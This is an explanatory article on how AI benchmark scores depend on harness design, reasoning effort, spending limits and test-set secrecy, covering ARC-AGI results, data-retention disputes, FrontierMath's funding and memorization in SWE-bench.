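| Model at high effort | Tasks answered | Accuracy on those | Score with missing as wrong | Score at medium effort |
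|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | about 30% | 53% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | about 26% | 42% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | about 1% | 2.9% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | about 2% | 2.3% |

At high effort, o3 scored 82% on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks it completed, compared with 53% at lower effort, but those tasks were unusually easy, so the difference does not establish that high effort improved its accuracy. Answers that came back first were more often right, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that lower effort settings were also less likely to solve. The 18% for o4-mini on ARC-AGI-2 is even less informative because it represents only two solved tasks.

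The lower figures aren't good estimates of ability either, because a failed connection doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the puzzle. If o3 had answered the other 63 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, its score could in principle have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize also compared medium and high effort on the same tasks, which is a much fairer test. On tasks that o3 solved at both levels, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. The extra tokens were wasted on these easier tasks, but the comparison can't show whether high effort would have solved some of the harder ones.

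Slow answers were also more often wrong, but long reasoning may not be the cause, since hard tasks take longer and the model is more likely to fail them. The same caution applies to Prucs and colleagues' finding that wrong answers usually took more computation than right ones. To find out whether extra reasoning helps, an evaluator has to vary the reasoning effort on the same tasks and include every task in the results.

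ARC Prize now counts a missing answer as wrong, which prevents a partial run from looking too good. This rule can also make a model look weak when the service running it is unreliable, much as ungraded conversations on TAU-bench made a harness look worse than it was. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that were graded beside each score. The entry for o3 at high effort would then have read "82%, 37 of 100 tasks answered", and readers would have known not to compare it with 53%.

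## How the software around the model changes both score and cost

In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing only the harness. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness gave the fairer score, and ARC Prize now tests models with both kinds.

### What the official harness discarded

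A language model keeps no information between calls, so the harness has to resend anything from move 3 that the model needs on move 50. ARC-AGI-3 makes this difficult because every move returns at least one new grid of 64 by 64 cells, written out as text, and a game can take hundreds of moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness sends the model its past moves, the resulting grids and any notes it wrote in its visible replies, but discards its private reasoning. A model might spend thousands of tokens working out what a button does and then press it, but on the next turn only the move and a short note remain from that work.

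According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness also deletes the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds at most about 42 grids.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.8 cleared three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five contradictory theories of how the game worked. ARC Prize blamed the model for committing to a wrong sub-goal. That may be right, but a harness could also cause a model to return to a theory it had already ruled out, by deleting the evidence against it.

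The instructions mattered as well. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with just an action, such as "ACTION1", and no notes, so none of their thinking carried over to the next turn. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to say explicitly that notes would carry forward, but it didn't rerun the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the old prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from the prompt.

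### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI looked into the low scores after reading ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's games. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol thought for a long time before each move but made little progress. OpenAI then rebuilt the harness with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, so the model has access to the plans behind its earlier moves. It also saves tokens, because the model doesn't have to work out the game from scratch every turn. If working out the game takes 5,000 tokens and choosing each move takes 1,000, then 100 moves take 105,000 tokens with retained reasoning and 600,000 without it.

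The second setting, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. A summary can omit details that matter later, but it can also preserve a rule learned at move 3 until move 300, when rolling truncation would have deleted the grids that revealed it. OpenAI adds that truncation keeps the history close to its maximum length for much of the game, which can slightly impair performance.

Rolling truncation probably also raises the cost of input. Providers generally apply the caching discount only to text that matches an earlier request from the beginning, and deleting the oldest messages changes the text near the beginning. At GPT-5.5's prices, 175,000 input tokens cost about 88 cents at the full rate and 9 cents at the cached rate. Over hundreds of moves, the difference could easily exceed the cost of the reasoning.

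With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with OpenAI's 38.3%, but OpenAI's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score. The ratio might not hold, and ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was better.

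ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In June, it said it had designed the public games to be easier, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them compared with about 1.5% on the semi-private games. By November, its testing policy described the public games as harder. The scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fit the June description.

### Whether every model should get the same harness

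ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that favours no provider. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and that a shared interface allows direct comparison between companies. Another advantage is that anyone reading the replays can see what the model carried forward, whereas retained reasoning hides part of this even from ARC Prize.

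OpenAI replies that evaluations usually measure the harness, the prompt and the interface settings as well as the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so it recommends comparing models under production settings. This recommendation suits OpenAI, but it also seems right for buyers, since few of them would run a long job with software that throws away the model's reasoning after every step.

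Giving every model the same interface can still favor some over others. A model that usually explains itself in its replies loses less when the harness discards private reasoning, and the problem with "ACTION1" replies shows that models differ in this habit. The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the shared harness put OpenAI at a further disadvantage.

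ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI systems, which is another argument for retaining a model's reasoning. People who play the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that preserves reasoning seems closer to the human test. The policy is also an argument against giving models a code interpreter, since the human testers didn't have one.

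Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

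Some harnesses make far more difference than OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games in three harnesses.

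| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's result includes some second tries. Zeng and colleagues first ran the model at xhigh effort, then used maximum effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. They followed the same procedure with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5, and reached about 99%.

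Schema would presumably fail Chollet's test, because its designers built it around these games. The boundary is still unclear, since writing a theory as a program and testing it would be useful on many other problems.

Harnesses with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research on PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps the whole history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores.

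ARC Prize tried OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in PRO-LONG and let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a new one, the Provider Adapter. The adapter uses the provider's own features for managing the history, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction.

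The benchmark has 55 semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's June thread. This fits its total of 135 games, which also includes 25 public and 55 private games. The costs per game below are ARC Prize's total costs divided by 55.

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Standard cost per game | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 | 96.7% | $23,457 | $426 |
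| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 | 98.0% | $21,298 | $387 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 | 98.4% | $19,285 | $351 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 | 98.4% | $18,147 | $330 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |

Every adapter run scored higher and cost less than every standard run, and the lowest adapter score was 34 points above the highest standard score. Of the twelve runs, only the adapter runs at high and maximum effort are on the Pareto frontier. High effort cost $1,485 more in total than maximum effort and scored 1.3 points higher, a gap that could be luck because ARC Prize ran each setting only once.

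More reasoning effort usually made the model cheaper to run. In the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort. In the standard harness, it fell by almost half between no reasoning and maximum effort, although it rose between low and medium. This is probably because a model that plays badly wastes moves, as Gemini 3 Flash Preview did on desktop tasks at low effort.

The standard score oddly fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at low effort. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may move some of that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness discards. The adapter keeps both, and with it the model scored slightly higher at low effort than with no reasoning. A single run at each setting isn't enough to confirm this guess.

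GPT-6 Astra partly made up for the lost reasoning by writing very compact notes. ARC Prize gives the example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, that they are carrying nothing, and the direction they face. Other notes listed the exact order for extending and shortening mechanisms in a game. Astra's notes were more precise and informative than those of earlier models, which probably helped in the standard harness, where a model can't look back at its private reasoning.

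The harness also changed how much the effort setting affected the score. The best and worst settings were 45 points apart in the standard harness but only about 3 points apart in the adapter, partly because no setting there had much room to improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. A buyer who saw only the standard results would conclude that the effort setting is crucial for these games, when changing the harness would raise the score much more for less money.

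ARC Prize also compared token use on the games that the model solved with both harnesses. The model did this in 167 of 480 possible cases across the public and semi-private sets, counting each effort level separately. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens in those cases. These were presumably the easier games, so the comparison leaves out those where the standard harness used the most tokens without reaching a solution. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster.

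Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web admits it did in its launch coverage. GPT-6 Astra's score came from the adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the standard harness. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there, which is still an eightfold increase in two months. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Willison reported both of its scores with their costs and noted that Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5, had no published result yet.

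### Runs above the spending limit

All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, the cheapest by 73%. At retail prices, they cost $358,503 in total. ARC Prize accepts free credits from AI companies, so it may not have paid that much, but its testing policy still allowed no exceptions in November. Notes on ARC Prize's leaderboard, dated after the Astra results, also say that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. These pages and ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra don't explain the exception.

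The limit could affect comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 had already exceeded it in June, and ARC Prize responded by promising a fixed maximum per game. An even split of $10,000 across the 55 games would allow $182 per game, but GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run averaged $315. If ARC Prize applied a maximum like this to GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 but lifted it for GPT-6 Astra, some of the difference between their scores would come from the budget. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing the limit it applied to each run.

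There was still a good reason to make an exception. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap strictly, it could not have shown that a model can play these games almost perfectly. It also published the costs, so readers could see that the result was expensive. Even the cheapest run, at $315 per game, cost about 18 times what a person earned for completing a game.

### Which model leads

By December 2026, the choice of harness determined which model came first. The table combines the standard scores that Faisal reports from ARC Prize's announcement with adapter scores from the same article, except for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores that doesn't name the harness. This is presumably an adapter score, since the model's standard score is much lower.

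| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about 2 in the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon is more than 30 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness but almost level with it in the adapter.

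All three models score so close to the maximum with the adapter that the small differences between them are weak evidence of which model is better. The standard harness still separates the models clearly, which is a good reason to keep using it. But the gaps on the standard harness probably depend partly on how well each model writes notes for itself. That skill helps when one agent has to hand a job to another, but it matters less to a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning.

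ARC Prize promised in September to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, but its list of results gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, without the harness or the cost. The same column contains GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard harness, GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter, and a score of 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Readers can't tell from the list whether Grok 4.7 was bad at the games or had to play them without its earlier reasoning.

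## How held-out, semi-private and private test sets work

Even when a score is reported with its cost and harness, it can mislead if the model was trained on the test tasks. Evaluators call this contamination and try to prevent it by withholding some tasks from developers. Whose computers run the model affects both how well evaluators can withhold those tasks and how much anyone can spend on the test.

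### How tasks get into a model

The simplest way for a benchmark's answers to reach a model is through its training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so if someone has posted the benchmark's tasks and answers online, a model may learn them. This can happen by accident, because people discuss test questions on forums and upload them with their code. A developer who removes the original file from the training data may still leave copies.

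Filters for exact copies also miss close variants. A rotated and recoloured ARC puzzle shares little text with the original but has essentially the same solution. A grid has eight orientations, counting reflections, and ten colours can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, so one puzzle can have up to about 29 million versions.

A developer can also train on new tasks of the same kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how a company could have done this once the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. People could label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and training could reward the model for exploring and working out rules. The model might learn something general, but it would probably improve more on this benchmark than on unfamiliar problems. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his co-authors accept that even a benchmark that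 resists memorisation can be "overfit" if its public and hidden tasks are too similar. Keeping the hidden tasks secret does little to prevent this, because the developer never needs to see them.

Developers can also tune a system against a leaderboard that shows them only scores. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a system to a hidden test of 120 tasks, and each version truly solves half of such tasks. The standard error of one score is

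$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{120}}\approx 4.6\text{ percentage points}$$

If the 20 scores are independent, the highest will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The team would report roughly 58% for a system that solves 50%, or about 61% if it tested 100 versions. Real versions of a system tend to fail on the same tasks, so the apparent gain is usually smaller, but it is still due to luck.

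The 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC contest made 15,154 submissions, or about ten each. ARC Prize (2025) limited the effect of repeated submissions by showing semi-private scores during the contest and running the private test only once, after the contest closed. A team could still tune its system to the semi-private tasks, but the prizes depended on the private ones.

### How contamination changes the cost

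Contamination can lower the cost as well as raise the score, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out. Suppose a model solves 10% of new tasks at low effort for 10 cents each, and 50% at high effort for $1 each, but has memorised a random fifth of the benchmark and spends only 2 cents on each of those tasks.

| | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
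| Low effort, all tasks new | 10% | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Low effort, a fifth memorised | 28% | $0.08 | $0.30 |
| High effort, all tasks new | 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| High effort, a fifth memorised | 60% | $0.80 | $1.34 |

Memorisation nearly triples the score at low effort but raises it by only a fifth at high effort. It also makes extra reasoning look less useful, since going from low to high effort adds 32 points instead of 40. A buyer who relied on the contaminated scores would expect low effort to work much better on new problems than it does.

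Evaluators can't reliably detect memorised answers by looking for short reasoning. Chollet and his co-authors give the example of an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro's low token count could mean either that it recognised the puzzle or that it saw the rule at once.

### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize divides its tasks by who can see them. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, besides the public ones.

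| Set | Who receives the tasks | What ARC Prize uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | anyone | research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests | verified scores of commercial models |
| Private | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | final contest scores |

The semi-private set needs the most rules because its tasks leave ARC Prize's control during every test. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider won't store the tasks or the model's replies. It also keeps web search off, because a model that looked up a puzzle could leak it to the web. Other tools, such as running code, are off by default. ARC Prize tells providers not to use the evaluation as a development tool, which should limit repeated tuning, and it turns down many test requests, partly to limit how often it sends out the hidden tasks.

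Companies that sell access to a model must also have more than $10 million a month in revenue. ARC Prize reasons that a large business has to satisfy customers with many different needs, so it has less to gain from a model that does well only on ARC puzzles. A start-up with few customers might gain more from one impressive score, especially when raising money. But the rule is imprecise, because large companies also advertise their scores, and a company with billions in revenue can easily afford to train on millions of puzzles without making its product worse. The rule also excludes honest small companies, although they can publish unverified results on a separate community leaderboard.

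ARC Prize accepts that some semi-private tasks may leak over time despite these precautions. Between 9 June and 20 November 2026, it listed ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 releases from 14 companies. If each company had a 1% chance of keeping the tasks despite its promise, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99<sup>14</sup>, or about 13%. Such a leak would mostly affect that company's own models, unless the tasks then spread. ARC Prize's main remedy is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that the most closely watched scores come from less exposed tasks.

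### Comparing public and hidden scores

A system that has overfitted to the public tasks should do worse on hidden ones. When an outside team submits a system for verification, ARC Prize therefore accepts the new score only if the system's public and semi-private scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the difference in difficulty between the two sets varies by version.

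The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is very strict, since it amounts to fewer than four tasks out of 120. If both sets were random samples of 120 equally hard tasks, a system that had not overfit and solved half of them would get scores that differed by more than the limit about 64% of the time. Even at 95% accuracy, this would happen more than a quarter of the time. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the sets, so the real rate is probably lower, but a gap of 4 or 5 points would still be weak evidence of overfitting.

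The ARC-AGI-3 limit has the opposite problem, because a system that scored 14% on the public games by memorising them and 0% on the hidden ones would pass. The limit couldn't have caught much when the best models scored below 10%, though it could catch a system that scored 90% on the public games and 40% on the hidden ones.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This is reasonable, but overfitting to the public tasks widens the gap, so a model with both problems could show the same gap as an uncontaminated one. The gap also shrinks without a leak as scores approach 100%, so it can reveal very little on ARC-AGI-1, where the best models now score 98.5%.

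Readers have to rely on ARC Prize for much of this, because nobody else can inspect the hidden tasks. Some of its money comes from the companies it tests, and when it announced its verification programme, it said five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. It discloses its donors, denies them access to hidden tasks, and requires staff and board members with an interest in a lab to stay out of decisions about that lab. A panel of outside academics reviews the policy but does not check every result.

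### Why the most secret test has a small budget

The owner of a closed model normally won't share its parameters (weights), because anyone with a copy could run the model. The evaluator therefore has to send the tasks to the owner's servers or to a cloud company that runs the model for the owner. This is why ARC Prize can test GPT or Claude only on the semi-private set.

For the private set, contestants submit software that runs on the tasks without an internet connection. This prevents the software from passing the tasks to anyone, and it also rules out commercial models. Contestants can use only models that they can download or train themselves and that fit on the contest's hardware.

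As a result, the best-protected scores are all at the low-cost end of the cost-accuracy chart. NVARC scored 24% on the private set at 20 cents per task, while Poetiq scored 54% on the semi-private set at about $30 per task. Expensive commercial models can't enter the private contest, so its results can't be used to check whether leaked tasks are raising those models' scores.

Closed models can't take the private test because its tasks must stay secret. The contest has a small budget and modest hardware because ARC Prize wants to reward efficiency and has to pay for thousands of submissions. ARC Prize could keep the tasks secret and still run a very large open model offline on expensive hardware, plotting its score at several levels of spending. This would give a cost-accuracy curve that reached much higher prices.

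### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize refused to run its semi-private tests on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June and, from the same day, required customers to let the company keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Customers with zero-retention agreements had to turn retention on to use Fable 5.

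ARC Prize would not expose its hidden tasks on those terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that ARC Prize would publish results if it could test the model without sharing the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their unpublished prompts.

The extra risk from 30 days of storage was probably small. Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default, only approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access. It also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. ARC Prize already had to trust companies to honor zero-retention agreements, because an outsider can't easily check that they delete everything.

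ARC Prize still had good reasons to refuse. Stored data can be stolen, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court once ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and that OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention. ARC tasks are also unusually easy to exploit once someone has them, since ordinary people can solve them for a few dollars each. Making an exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder to refuse others.

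The refusal left buyers without a verified score for a leading model. Anyone could still run Fable 5 on public tasks, as Zeng and colleagues did with the Schema harness. In July, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's list of results still has no score for Fable 5 on that benchmark. The 20% may have come from the public games.

Anthropic had withdrawn the model on 12 June after the US government intervened. The retention rule still applied when Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as Lutkus (2026) warned customers in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. ARC Prize did test Claude Opus 5 on its release later that month. Opus 5 is not on the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so customers could use it with zero retention.

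Pressure from paying customers seems to have ended the deadlock. Banks, hospitals and law firms had the same objection as ARC Prize, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic changed course after talks with more than 100 businesses. It announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

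ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, along with results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It probably ran the tests under the temporary option, because its policy still requires zero retention from every provider. The list doesn't confirm this, because it doesn't give the date or terms of the test. The 9 June date on the Fable 5 entry is the day the model came out.

Retention rules could also let companies avoid tests they expect to do badly on. Fable 5's high scores suggest this wasn't Anthropic's motive, but a leaderboard could help readers by listing the models it was unable to test and explaining why.

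When a model is tested on its owner's servers, the owner also controls whether a question gets answered and which model answers it. Anthropic screened prompts to Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and either refused the ones it flagged or, if the evaluator allowed it, passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI, a company that tests models, measured 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.6% when refusals were counted as wrong. Neither figure measures how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question itself.

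### When a developer owns the test

Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which surprised some of the mathematicians who had written its problems.

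Epoch AI set out the terms in a January 2025 statement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had both the problems and the solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

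The agreement dealt with the most obvious danger, but OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. A company that can run a benchmark as often as it likes can use the results to choose between versions of a model, the same kind of tuning that a leaderboard allows. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath. The arrangement made OpenAI's score harder to trust, even if OpenAI never did this.

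The holdout set is a sensible check because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the held-out problems. But it has only 50 problems. For a model that solves about half of them, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points either way, so a modest advantage from having the solutions could easily go unnoticed.

Withholding the solutions protects FrontierMath better than it would protect ARC-AGI. Someone who obtained an ARC puzzle could pay a person to solve it in minutes, but a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days. This protection weakens as models improve, because a company could run its own model on a problem many times and train on its most common answer.

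Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is mostly public. The organisers published 2,500 questions with their answers and kept a separate private set to check for overfitting. Anyone can therefore reproduce a score on the public questions with any model and any budget. But readers have to trust developers to have kept those questions out of training, and the organisers to run the private check and report any suspicious gap between public and private scores.

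### Questions newer than the model

Some evaluators don't need to keep questions secret because they use ones that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from online contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics contests, research papers and news articles.

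This removes the link between secrecy and cost, because it doesn't matter if a provider stores a question that is already public. Evaluators can therefore test closed models at any price without a retention agreement. But they have to trust the developer's statement of when the training data ends, unless they test an already released version as soon as the questions appear.

A new question can closely resemble an old one because people who write contest problems reuse ideas, sometimes without knowing it. If a contest took place after a model's training data was collected, the model can't have trained on its problems, but it may have trained on an earlier problem with the same solution.

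Refreshed questions also make it harder to compare models over time. If a model scores 60% on the spring questions and its successor scores 65% on the autumn ones, the autumn set may just have been easier. To compare their costs fairly, the evaluator has to run both models on the same new questions. That means paying to run the older model again, which is impossible if its owner has withdrawn it.

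## How far hidden test sets prevent contamination

Hidden test sets can expose a system that does well only on tasks like the ones its developers studied. The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. It scored 39% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists more pairs of scores, and the gaps vary widely.

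| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |

The people named in the table built their systems for ARC, while ARC Prize gave the two commercial models a plain prompt. In 2024, ARC Prize already treated a gap of more than 10 points as overfitting, but it still listed the entry from Akyürek's team.

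The gaps between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1 can reflect task difficulty as well as overfitting, because the public tasks are easier. GPT-4o's 4-point gap could come from the easier tasks, from public tasks in its training data, or from both.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8k, a public benchmark of school word problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 unpublished problems that people wrote in the same style and at the same difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Many of the leading models showed little or no gap. They may not have been trained on the old questions, or they may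 have been good enough at arithmetic that memorising the answers hardly helped.

*ARC-AGI-2* explains that ARC Prize sorted the benchmark's tasks into public, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point between them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that scores fell by an average of 10.8 points from public to semi-private tasks on ARC-AGI-1, but by only 2.0 on ARC-AGI-2. Better matching probably explains much of the smaller drop. Only 11 of the 82 papers in that comparison reported both scores, so the averages come from a small and possibly unusual group.

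### What happened to SWE-bench

Software benchmarks show that public answers can badly compromise an evaluation. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a real bug in an open-source Python project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its repair is checked by tests it can't see during the evaluation. However, the original repair has been on the web for years.

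OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of it for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked some of them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

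A model's ability to recite a repair shows that it has seen the repair, but not how much its score rose as a result. Flawed tasks provide better evidence of the effect on scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required something missing from the description, such as a function with a particular name. A programmer working from the description would usually fail such a test, but someone who remembered the original repair could pass.

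GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass these tasks only through memorization or lucky guesses, a model that relied on neither could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains would have come increasingly from memorization or luck.

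OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found less contamination and no case of a model reciting a complete fix word for word. But the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

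Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs. Excluding those tasks, OpenAI's reviewers judged in both reviews that roughly a quarter of the benchmark was unfair to correct solutions. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought it should fail. It may have remembered the repairs or guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers believed.

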